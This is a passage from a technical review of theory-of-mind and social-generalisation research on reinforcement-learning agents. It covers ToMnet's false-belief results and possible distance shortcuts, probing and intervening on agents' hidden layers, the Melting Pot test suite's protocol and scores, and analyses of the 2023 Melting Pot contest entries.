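The training also needs the agents' reports as labels, and nobody has a comparable record of what people believe from moment to moment. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that the method will probably not scale in its current form, both for this reason and because no system could predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, as people perhaps do. *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022) tries this. In one set of tests with three objects in a line, an observer that had learned to attribute beliefs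 picked the right target 43.5% of the time when the target was in view, compared with 36.2% for a version without beliefs. With the target out of view, the figures were 16.6% and 11.6%. The advantage was similar when the observed agents were much worse planners than the observer, so the method does not require the two to think exactly alike. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, also use an agent's own experience to infer what others believe.

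### The rule that distant changes matter little

ToMnet's success may have a simpler explanation, which is that it learned only that agents respond to what is near them. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees everything up to two cells away and nothing beyond, so the things it can't see are always the more distant ones. The gradual tailing-off looks more like a rule about distance than knowledge of a window with an edge, although any imperfectly trained network might blur the edge.

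The simplest form of this explanation, a single rule about distance, cannot account for the experiment with different fields of view. An agent with a 9 by 9 window can see a swap three cells away, while one with a 3 by 3 window cannot, and ToMnet predicted different responses from them. A rule with a separate radius for each agent could still explain this result, since ToMnet could estimate the radius from how close an agent usually gets to an object before turning towards it.

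The training without swaps also rules out the possibility that ToMnet had memorised how agents react to them. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) similarly criticises ToMnet-N, a related network that accurately predicted movements in a false-belief test. It attributes this success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. Such patterns cannot fully explain the original ToMnet's predictions, which looked the same when its training data contained no false-belief scenarios.

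ToMnet probably also needs some record of what has happened in the episode. Agents with a memory walk back to objects they saw earlier but can no longer see, and an observer that ignored everything far from the agent would predict these return trips badly. When the researchers gave ToMnet the mental state embedding of a different agent, its action loss rose from 0.73 to 1.20, so its predictions depend on its summary of the current episode. That summary may contain what the agent has seen, or only where the agent has been. In recordings without swaps, an object is always where the agent last saw it, so the training does not require ToMnet to distinguish the two locations.

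To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to separate distance from visibility. Walls that block the view would do it, and so would a delay between the swap and the prediction:

| Swap | Prediction from distance alone | Prediction from what the agent has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the agent, behind a wall | Agent responds | Agent does not respond |
| Far away, in plain view along a corridor | Agent does not respond | Agent responds |
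| Close by and in view, after which the experimenter moves the agent away | Agent does not respond | Agent responds |

The last test would work even in the existing mazes, since the experimenters already force agents along a path. *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (Horschler, Berke and colleagues) turns competing accounts of how primates understand each other into computational models and tests how well each one explains the animals' behaviour. Researchers could test two models of ToMnet's predictions in the same way, one with a radius for each agent and the other with a record of what each agent has seen.

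All of these tests would still take place in small grids, with an observer that sees the whole grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues list both as limits of their work. Seeing the whole grid makes the task much easier, because ToMnet is always given the objects' positions and has to infer only what the agent has missed. The watcher in the berry field has only a partial view, so it may be unable to tell whether a walker heading north is mistaken or has seen something the watcher hasn't.

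### Shortcuts, in apes and in agents

A rule about distance is an example of what Aru and colleagues call a shortcut, a simple decision rule that earns a high score without the process the researchers had in mind. Training rewards an agent only for its score, so the agent can learn a shortcut if one is enough. Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for several well-known tasks. In ToMnet's false-belief test, the shortcut would be some combination of positions and distances. In repeated games of cooperation, an agent that appears to predict its opponent may just be copying the opponent's last move. Aru and colleagues say they are not claiming that the networks used these shortcuts. Two of the studies on their list are earlier work by their own group at the University of Tartu.

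Researchers had the same argument about chimpanzees. In a 2000 experiment, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other with food between them. The subordinate got more food when the dominant one could not see one of the pieces, as if the subordinate understood what its rival could see. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) ran eight experiments to replicate this result and test other interpretations. They robustly replicated the finding that chimpanzees obtained more of the hidden food, but replication alone does not show how the animals do it.

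Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a grid version of this experiment. The subordinate is a learning agent that gains 1,000 points for eating food the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see. The dominant does not learn, and it sees everything in the half of the grid it faces. Food at the same distance may be visible or hidden, so a rule based only on distance would fail. After 20 million steps of training, the best subordinate took 93.4% of the unseen food and avoided the seen food in 99.3% of cases.

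In *Mind the Gap*, Aru and colleagues object that the agent could work out what the dominant sees using only geometry, from the positions of the dominant and the food and the direction the dominant faces. That is true, but nothing else determines what the dominant sees in this grid, so any correct method must do an equivalent calculation. The objection matters more when the environment changes. The original chimpanzee experiments also used obstacles to hide the food, and an agent that had learned only the geometry of an open grid would wrongly treat food behind an obstacle as visible. Labash and colleagues point out this difference. They also note that children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training on them, and for that reason they describe what their agents do as "level 0" perspective taking.

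*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of tasks based on competition over food. A small recurrent network with no components designed for theory of mind reached high accuracy when trained on the full variety of tasks, but had trouble generalising. High accuracy after training on every kind of case is therefore weak evidence of a general understanding of what others see.

The Sally-Anne test was meant for subjects who had not been trained on it. As Aru and colleagues remark, children do not acquire theory of mind by taking the test repeatedly. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers slide from "passes the test" to "can attribute a false belief" and then to "has theory of mind". For ToMnet, the evidence supports a claim between the first two. The network correctly predicts how an agent with a false belief will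 act, even without such cases in its training data, but so far only where it could have used distance as a proxy for visibility.

Aru and colleagues think this research still has value even if the networks use shortcuts. Adults also take shortcuts when they are busy with something else, and psychologists distinguish a fast, inflexible way of following what others think from a slower, more flexible one. Aru and colleagues recommend training the networks in much more varied worlds and then looking inside them.

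### Reading others' goals from a network

Two of the Tartu studies did look inside agents that act. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks, one each, without colliding. They then trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's hidden layers which landmark another agent would end up on. The probe's high initial accuracy was suspect because one agent nearly always went to the same landmark, so the probe could score well by always predicting that landmark. The researchers therefore retrained the agents with their order shuffled in every episode, which kept them from settling into fixed roles.

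With shuffled agents, the probe was right 50% to 70% of the time using the first hidden layer, compared with 33% for guessing. It was less accurate using the agent's raw observations or the second hidden layer. The comparison with raw observations is important because a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles alone, includes a check for the same problem. In the landmark task, the first hidden layer evidently makes the other agents' destinations easier to read.

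Matiisen and colleagues' conclusion that the agents model each other's intentions seems too strong. These networks have no memory, and an agent observes where the others are but not how fast or in which direction they are moving, so any information the probe recovers must come from a snapshot of everyone's positions. The probe also does better than chance at the first step, before the others' behaviour has revealed much. A layer that computes who is closest to which landmark would explain both facts. Aru and colleagues later named the starting layout as a possible shortcut for this task.

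Labash and colleagues probed their subordinate agents for whether the dominant agent could see the food. They had trained four types of agent, which differed in whether they saw, and whether they moved, relative to their own heading or to fixed compass directions. The probe reliably recovered the answer from three types, but only the type that both saw and moved relative to its own heading learned the task well. At least two types therefore had the information and still performed poorly. The researchers think much of the difficulty lay in turning what the agent saw into the right movements.

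### Whether the policy uses the information

To find out whether a policy uses the information a probe can read, researchers have to change that information and see what the agent does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls such interventions an important validity check on probing. Neither Tartu study included one, though Aru and colleagues recommend removing the part of the network that seems to carry the information and seeing whether the agent can still do the task.

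For a linear probe, the part to remove can be a single direction in the hidden state. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that the probe reads, the experimenter replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v,$$

which deletes what $h$ contains along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. In the food task, $v$ would be the direction that separates "the dominant sees the food" from "the dominant does not". If the subordinate went on avoiding watched food just as well, its policy would not depend on that direction. If it began to make mistakes, the experimenter would still need to remove some random directions for comparison, because damage of any kind can make an agent worse. A more specific test would be to set the value along $v$ to its opposite. An agent that uses the information should then walk up to food in full view of the dominant, and leave hidden food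 alone.

Behaviour can provide some evidence that an agent uses information about its partners, without any changes to its network. The kitchen agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues, for example, reassigned the work after a change of partner. It also matched jobs to its partners' speeds more closely than the comparison agents did. The agent presumably uses its memory to do this, but it may not use the particular direction that a probe finds there.

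Interventions are harder to interpret when several agents interact. If the experimenter deletes a piece of the watcher's memory and the watcher turns north instead of south, the walker may respond, which changes the rest of the episode for both agents. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem for agents built on language models, where a change to one output also changes the history that later decisions depend on. It deletes a direction from the model's internal state and then reruns the rest of the game. The same procedure would suit reinforcement-learning agents, since a false belief about a co-player may have no effect on reward at the next step but reduce it greatly twenty steps later.

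## How Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players

Probes and interventions require access to an agent's network. Researchers can evaluate an agent without this access by putting it among unfamiliar agents and adding up the reward it earns. Melting Pot, the test suite that Leibo and colleagues built at DeepMind, does this for groups of agents in many different games. They motivate it with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or so popular that they mostly meet each other, so the cars have to drive well in either case.

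### The protocol

Each Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical part of a game. In the berry field, it would be the hedges, the patches and the rule by which berries regrow. The background population consists of bots, which are agents that the researchers trained beforehand. The agents under test are called the focal population.

Researchers may train focal agents on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, even one that reveals co-players' observations during training, but they may not train them with the bots. The agents' weights stay fixed during the test, so an agent can learn about an unfamiliar co-player only through its memory of the episode.

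The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal players:

$$\bar R(f \mid \mathcal M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is a substrate with $N$ players, $m$ of them focal. The number $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and $R_i$ is player $i$'s total reward in an episode. The expectation averages over random draws of focal players from the focal population $f$ and of bots from the background population $g$. If six focal players earn 10 points each and two bots earn 25 each, the score is 10.

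The bots do not learn during the test either, and a new set of bots turns the same field into a new problem.

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, for example, a game for eight, the researchers vary the mixture of players. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then confront each other in pairs. Two players who hold only cooperate tokens earn 3 each, and two who hold only defect tokens earn 1 each. When a player with only defect tokens meets one with only cooperate tokens, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing.

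- In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players. One focal agent might join seven bots that always cooperate.
- In resident mode, focal players are the majority, for example six of them with two bots that always defect.
- In universalization mode, there are no bots. The researchers draw one focal agent and fill all eight places with copies of it, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

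A few scenarios split the eight players into two groups of four. A lone defector does very well as a visitor among cooperators, but eight copies of it each earn a reward of only 1 per encounter.

Universalization also shows when a group relies on a division of labour. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE earned 237.9 points each in training, but copies of a single agent earned 1.5. Some of the agents had learned specialised jobs that were useful only if others did the rest.

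### How the researchers make strangers

Creating a new test world for reinforcement learning takes about as much work as creating a new computer game. It takes much less work to create new co-players for an existing world, because reinforcement learning automates most of the process.

A designer decides how the bot should behave and rewards that behaviour. The game software registers events, such as one player eating an apple or zapping another with a beam, and the designer can attach a reward to any of them. This makes a bot easier to train than a focal agent, which has to learn from pixels and the game's ordinary reward. For an early version of a rock-paper-scissors game, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (*Options as responses*, 2019) trained specialists by adding 10 points for each item of one type that an agent collected and subtracting 5 for each item of another type.

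When a behaviour is too complicated to teach with a single reward, the designers train one bot to pursue several goals on command and write a short program that switches between them. They used this method to make a bot that cleans a polluted river only if other players are cleaning it.

The bots also have to cope with focal agents they have never encountered, so the researchers train them alongside agents likely to resemble future focal agents. For example, bots that specialize in rock, paper or scissors trained with "free" bots that received only the game's normal reward. Finally, each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, and the researchers reject it if it does not behave as they intended.

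This method can produce bots that behave in ways no existing agent has learned. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two agents have to guard a room together and trust each other not to take all the apples. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn this, so they penalised their bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot then guarded one entrance and ate only the apples on its own side. The researchers acknowledge that the bots don't understand trust, but this behaviour made them dependable partners for any agent that did.

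The first release had 21 substrates for two to sixteen players and about 85 scenarios, or roughly four sets of strangers for each world.

### Rock, paper, scissors on a map

In Running with Scissors in the Matrix, two players collect rock, paper and scissors items until one zaps the other. The game then compares their inventories. Each player sees a 5 by 5 window and its own inventory, but not its opponent's.

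An inventory counts as a mixed strategy. If a player holds $\rho_i$ items of type $i$, the weight of that type is $v_i = \rho_i / \sum_j \rho_j$. The player who fires the beam is the row player and earns

$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

with rows and columns in the order rock, paper, scissors. The other player earns the negative of this. Suppose the watcher holds 75% paper and 25% rock, and its opponent holds 80% rock and 20% paper. Against this opponent, pure paper would earn 0.8 and pure rock would lose 0.2. The watcher earns $0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.55$.

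Real inventories are never this clean, because both players start with one item of each type. If one player adds $m$ items of the winning type and the other adds $n$ items of the losing type, the payoff works out as

$$\frac{m}{m+3} \cdot \frac{n}{n+3}.$$

The winner earns 0.39 when each player has added five items, but only 0.06 when each has added one. Collecting more of one type increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, since a player who has committed to the wrong type loses as much as the winner earns.

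The formula also shows how much an agent can gain by watching its opponent. If the opponent is equally likely to go for any of the three types, every choice earns 0 on average. But if the agent finds rocks missing from a place that usually has them, it might raise its estimate that the opponent is collecting rock to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the other types. Collecting five paper items would then earn an average of $0.6 \times 0.39 - 0.2 \times 0.39$, or about 0.16. If the agent were certain the opponent was collecting rock, it would expect the full 0.39. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed the game with this kind of scouting in mind. In their version, 18 of the 36 items kept the same type from episode to episode, so a gap on the map could reveal what the opponent had taken.

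One scenario calls for deception. Its bot has learned to look at what its opponent is collecting and pick the counter. The agent being tested can pick up a rock in full view, let the bot collect paper, and then collect scissors. Holding the rock lowers the reward for five scissors against five paper from 0.39 to 0.28, but without it the bot would have had no reason to choose paper. To plan this, the agent has to anticipate what the bot will expect of it, which is the fourth item on the list of what modelling a strategic actor involves.

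No agent in the 2021 tests managed it, not even the exploiters, which were trained directly on each test scenario. Exploiters earned 0.37 to 0.39 against a bot that always played the same type, but 0.00 when the bot could be any of the three specialists and 0.00 against the bot that could be tricked. They had learned which item to collect against a known opponent, but not how to find out which opponent they faced, even after up to a billion steps of practice. The best of the ordinary agents, trained with OPRE, earned 0.06 and 0.02 in the two scenarios where exploiters earned 0.00.

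### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues compared three training algorithms. A3C is a well-established general method, and V-MPO is a newer one that did very well on single-agent tasks. OPRE is designed for games with several agents and learns a set of responses to choose from. Every agent trained for a billion steps. Each algorithm trained only one group of agents per substrate, so small differences between algorithms are weak evidence that one is better than another.

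The researchers also trained a prosocial variant of each algorithm, in which every agent's reward is the group's average reward. They left this variant out of zero-sum games, where the average is always zero. To put games with different point systems on one scale, they converted each return $R$ into

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the worst and best returns that any agent achieved in the scenario. The worst is often that of an agent that acts at random, and the best is often the exploiter's.

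V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The three were close in games with mixed motives, and V-MPO's lead came from competitive games. No algorithm learned the two cooking games at all.

Prosocial agents often did well in training and badly with strangers. These are average returns for A3C in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix:

| Players | A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|
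| Eight agents that trained together | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Eight copies of one agent | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| Six agents, two bots that always defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One agent, seven bots that always cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| One agent, seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |

The prosocial agents' training returns were nearly three times those of the ordinary agents. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection by about the same ratio, so the prosocial agents had probably learned to cooperate and the ordinary ones to defect. The prosocial agents trained only with other prosocial agents, so they had no chance to learn how to respond to a defector.

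Stag Hunt in the Matrix shows the same weakness more clearly. Hunting hare earns 2 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 in training, compared with 29.5 for ordinary ones. When a prosocial agent joined seven hare hunters, it earned 2.4, compared with 26.4 for an ordinary OPRE agent and 1.3 for an agent acting at random.

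Leibo and colleagues conclude that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies, so defectors can exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents in the table also earned very little among seven bots that always cooperate. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which expands the suite, notes that cooperate tokens often run out in this scenario because everyone wants them. The shortage may partly explain the low scores, although the prosocial agents also competed for these tokens in training and still earned 20.0.

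Clean Up was the exception. Seven players eat apples that grow in an orchard, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and players have to leave the orchard to clean the river. An ordinary agent that leaves to clean gives up apples while the others eat. All three ordinary algorithms earned 0.0 in training. Prosocial agents receive a share of every apple that their cleaning makes possible, and the prosocial version of V-MPO earned 188.6. It also did better with unfamiliar co-players. When three bots that never clean joined four focal agents, the prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4, while ordinary agents still earned nothing.

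The main score doesn't measure how well the bots do. An agent can score highly by exploiting them, as the ordinary agents did with the cooperators. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' average return, as a possible sign of how an agent would affect people. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents.

### Why the best possible score is unknown

Other agents often earn more than an exploiter, even though the exploiter trains on the test itself, so its return is not a reliable upper limit. One reason is that some bots are too strong to learn from. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a contest between two teams, exploiters earned −990.4, the same as random play, because an agent that loses every time gets no signal about how to improve. Ordinary V-MPO agents, which had trained against opponents that improved at the same pace, earned −3.2, close to a draw.

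Exploiters are also selfish. In Clean Up with three free riders, the exploiters earned 0.0 because each left the cleaning to the others. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards would give a better upper limit in such games.

These failures distort the scores. V-MPO's return of −3.2 was the best in the King of the Hill scenario, so its score is a perfect 1. The lower end of the scale can also make scores misleading. In one kitchen scenario, a focal agent joins three bots that know how to cook. A3C agents had never delivered a dish in training, yet they earned 211.7 points here, evidently from the bots' work. Returns ranged from 125.0 to 268.9, so A3C's score is 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the random agent.

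### Melting Pot 2.0 and faster copies

The 2022 version has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also allows players to have different roles, with different observations and actions, so a game can include predators and prey. Several games come in a two-player version with many encounters per episode, which gives an agent time to learn about a particular partner. Some rewards also changed, so raw returns from the two versions are not comparable. The reward for a win in Running with Scissors is now 10 instead of 1, and the reward for betraying a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 5 instead of 4.

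Agapiou and colleagues ran each algorithm three times per substrate, and the ranking reversed. A3C, which they renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. They think ACB gained most from PopArt, a component that rescales learning when rewards vary greatly in size. In 2021, V-MPO had PopArt but A3C did not. The original ranking may therefore have had little to do with how well each algorithm deals with unfamiliar co-players. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in several games besides Clean Up, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

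The 2022 paper also lists the scenarios in which exploiters did no better than random agents, and warns that its scores in a game called Coins can be misleading. The random agent does so badly there that every other agent appears to do well, although none learned to cooperate.

Melting Pot is fairly slow because its games run on ordinary processors. *SocialJax* (2025) offers a set of social dilemmas that run on graphics chips and other accelerators. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) also rebuilt some of the token-collecting games for speed, using an 8 by 8 grid instead of 23 by 15, no walls, and inventories that start empty. It placed the tokens at random, because an agent may be able to solve a game with fixed positions without using its memory. Because of these changes, results from the rebuilt games do not carry over directly to the Melting Pot games of the same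 names.

Researchers also use the original in different ways. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests agents in a mining game with three of the official bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type. *CoDreamer* (2024), which is about communication between agents, deliberately leaves out the scenarios and trains and tests only on the substrates. A good result on Melting Pot may therefore not involve any unfamiliar co-players.

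### What a high score shows about modelling others

An agent that models its co-players should do well in these tests, but so might an agent with a fixed way of playing that works with most strangers. The Prisoner's Dilemma results contain a likely example. One scenario, designed to test reciprocity, places agents among bots that retaliate after two defections. Leibo and colleagues expected that the best strategy would probably be to cooperate until near the end of the episode. The ordinary A3C agents had apparently learned simply to defect, yet they scored 0.85, earning 52.3 compared with 60.8 for exploiters and 5.0 for random play. The rules may have helped them, because the player with the lower payoff in an encounter has to sit out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, and a defector never earns less than its partner.

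The two-player version in Melting Pot 2.0 has the same problem. In three of its ten scenarios, an agent that always defects earns the highest return. Agapiou and colleagues note that with an unfamiliar partner, an agent would be wiser to cooperate first and see how the partner responds. In those scenarios, this cautious agent will score slightly lower than one that ignores its partner.

Several scenarios together can provide better evidence than any one of them. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, players earn a point only if they hold the same colour. A visitor meets seven bots that all collect A in one scenario, B in another and C in a third. An agent that always collects A earns one point per encounter in the first scenario and nothing in the other two. One that always collects an even mixture earns a third of a point per encounter in all three. Any fixed policy averages one third across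 the three scenarios. In 2021, A3C agents earned a total of 5.4 in these scenarios and exploiters earned 10.1, so A3C reached about 53% of the exploiters' return. OPRE reached 30%. The comparison is rough because the number of encounters varies and exploiters are not perfect, but it suggests that the A3C agents adapted a little to the bots around them.

Agapiou and colleagues built a similar check into the Territory games, where players claim walls that produce reward. In one scenario of the Inside Out version, four focal agents share the map with a bot that does nothing. In another, one focal agent shares it with four such bots and could claim nearly everything. If agents do well in the first and badly in the second, they probably never noticed that the bots were passive. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses entries to a later Melting Pot competition. It identifies which of 16 demands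 are present in each scenario, so researchers can compare results by demand instead of relying on one average.

An agent can adapt to its co-players without modelling what they want or expect. For example, it can follow the local colour by picking up whatever its neighbours pick up. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, would do well in most of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios in which the partner reacts. It would also handle a partner that defects until someone punishes it, because copying a defection punishes the partner. Aru and colleagues described this shortcut for repeated games of cooperation.

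An agent can sometimes win without observing its opponent, even in a scenario that seems to require anticipating the opponent's reactions. In the repeated version of Running with Scissors, one bot always plays whatever beats the focal agent's previous choice. If the agent has just played rock, the bot will play paper next, so the agent should play scissors. The bot then plays rock, and the agent should play paper. An agent that keeps cycling through scissors, paper and rock therefore wins every encounter after the first, without using any information about the bot's moves.

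Another scenario in the same game closes this loophole. A quarter of the time, the opponent is the bot just described. Otherwise it is a bot that changes its choice once, after the first encounter, and then keeps the new one. Cycling doesn't help against the second bot, and an agent that sticks to one choice repeatedly loses to the first. To beat both, an agent has to identify its opponent from the early encounters and remember which one it is. The algorithms that Agapiou and colleagues tested scored close to random on the Running with Scissors games.

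## Competition results and language-model agents

The researchers who published the first Melting Pot results had built the games, the bots and the tested agents themselves. In 2023, they ran a contest for outside teams, together with MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The contest attracted more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries and the results.

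### Four games and 51 hidden scenarios

Each team submitted a focal population for each of four games: Clean Up, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, Allelopathic Harvest, and Territory: Rooms. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players eat and replant berries. Berries of the most common colour ripen faster, so everyone gains if the players settle on one colour, but some players prefer red and others green. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim the walls around them for reward. They can also break through walls and permanently remove other players from the game.

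During development, teams had 22 public scenarios and the code for the bots in them. For the next ten days, they could also see their scores on 12 hidden scenarios, three per game, and adjust their agents. For the final, the organisers ran up to three entries from each of 23 teams on all 51 hidden scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each. The 51 included the 12 earlier scenarios, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test.

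The contest had looser rules than the original protocol, which forbids training with the test bots. Teams could use the public bots however they liked, and the organisers drew the hidden scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones, varying features such as the number of focal agents and the mixture of bots. One leading team trained with the public bots but found that this slowed training without helping much.

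The contest, hosted on AIcrowd, scored each scenario on a scale where 0 is the worst baseline from Melting Pot 2.0 and 1 is the best (AIcrowd, 2023). An entry can score below 0 or above 1. Its score for each game is the average of its scenario scores, and its final score is the average across the four games. An entry that scores 2.0 in two games and 0.4 in the other two therefore gets 1.2 and beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all four.

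Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

### A winner that recognised its own copies

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game and used no machine learning. The programs used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest path around obstacles.

In Territory: Rooms, every Marlshmallows agent starts with the same sequence of turns and shots of the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't perform it, the agent treats that neighbour as a bot. Agents that first see each other later in the game fire the claiming beam once as a greeting. Because there are only eight other players to greet, an agent that fires the beam more than eight times must be a bot. The agents then take walls from the bots, shoot any bot they can reach and keep out of the bots' range.

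In Clean Up, the agents start with a similar routine. They walk to the west wall and line up, and at step 35 the two closest to the water become cleaners while the others go to eat apples. Agents from the team monkey_king, which also wrote rules by hand, did nearly the same. They met by step 30, counted their teammates and divided the work according to the number. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which the bots clean the river once a focal agent starts cleaning. The focal agents lined up to recognise each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples.

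This handshake is a private convention, much like that of the two players who always pick the green card. It worked here because all the focal agents in a scenario came from the same team. An agent can use the handshake to identify its copies but not to learn what a stranger wants or expects, and it is useless to a single focal agent among bots.

Teams that trained their agents also wanted them to recognise their teammates. The team rookie trained agents on the group's total reward, and planned for its Allelopathic Harvest agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise each other. The team had mixed up red and blue in its code, and noticed only on the last day. MeltingTeam thought the ideal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with its teammates and defect against bots. It could not find a way to distinguish teammates from bots in the images, so it trained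 agents to cooperate with everyone by giving them a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome.

The team Tess-v1 rewarded particular actions. In its version of Clean Up, whenever any agent ate an apple, agents that had cleaned the river in the last ten steps also received a reward. This reward targets the problem that had left ordinary agents with no apples in 2021.

Trivedi and colleagues found that when teams earned high focal returns, the bots often earned low ones, especially if the team had written its rules by hand. In one recording from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the land. The two top teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, which the scoring allowed. The organisers say in hindsight that they should have ranked teams game by game and used several measures of social welfare.

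They attribute the handwritten programs' success to simple rules and repeated refinement, since developers could watch their agents play, find a weakness and fix it. The developers therefore did much of the modelling of other players. For example, MonkeyKing's agents start defecting after repeated defections because a person thought of that response in advance.

### Inferring abilities from scores

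*Beyond the high score* examines whether the best of 26 entries succeeded through social ability. The organisers had labelled the 51 scenarios with 16 social demands, but some were duplicates. For instance, partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios. The analysis dropped the duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores. Seven demands remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, prosocial behaviour towards newcomers, and playing as a visitor.

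If an entry's scores fall whenever a scenario calls for reciprocity, the entry is probably bad at reciprocity. The analysis turns this idea into a statistical model, which it fits separately to each entry:

$$\lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j, \qquad \Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}.$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if scenario $i$ makes demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$, the base chance, replaces $\theta_j$ when the demand is absent. The product $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. The fitting procedure starts by treating all values of $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then finds the values that best explain the observed scores.

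For one of the winner's entries, the estimates are 0.837 for base chance, 0.416 for reciprocity and 0.974 for playing as a visitor. The expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands is $0.837^7$, or 0.29. It is $0.837^6 \times 0.416$, or 0.14, if the scenario demands only reciprocity, and 0.33 if it demands only playing as a visitor.

For most entries, these profiles predicted scores better than the entry's own average did, though two standard machine-learning methods did slightly better still. For several entries, no method worked well, and the paper interprets only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The test was also easy, because the model was apparently mostly predicting new episodes of scenarios it had already been fitted to. Each scenario supplied 16 scores for most entries, each an average over five episodes, and the analysis held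 back a fifth of all scores for testing. It apparently split individual scores rather than whole scenarios, since the 653 training scores do not divide evenly into groups of 16.

The estimates for four entries show how uneven the profiles are. Team 1 is the contest winner, and the last two entries had lower scores than the first two:

| Entry | Base chance | Visitor | Reciprocity | Convention following |
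|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Team 5, entry 9 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

Small differences in base chance lead to larger differences in expected score because the model multiplies this number by itself up to seven times. Without any demands, the expected score is 0.33 for Team 2's entry and 0.19 for Team 8's. *Beyond the high score* concludes that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. Several entries that used learning had similarly high base chances, so high base chances were not limited to entries with handwritten rules.

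Some of the link between high scores and high base chances is built into the model, because $\rho$ affects the expected score in every scenario that lacks at least one demand. Reciprocity and convention following did not rise along with the scores, which is more informative, but the low estimate for reciprocity may reflect one game rather than a general weakness. The winner's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma prioritizes collecting defect tokens, and an earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues, which treated each game as a separate demand, found the winner especially weak in that game. *Beyond the high score* does not include the games in its model and lists this among its limitations.

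### Melting Pot scores without strangers

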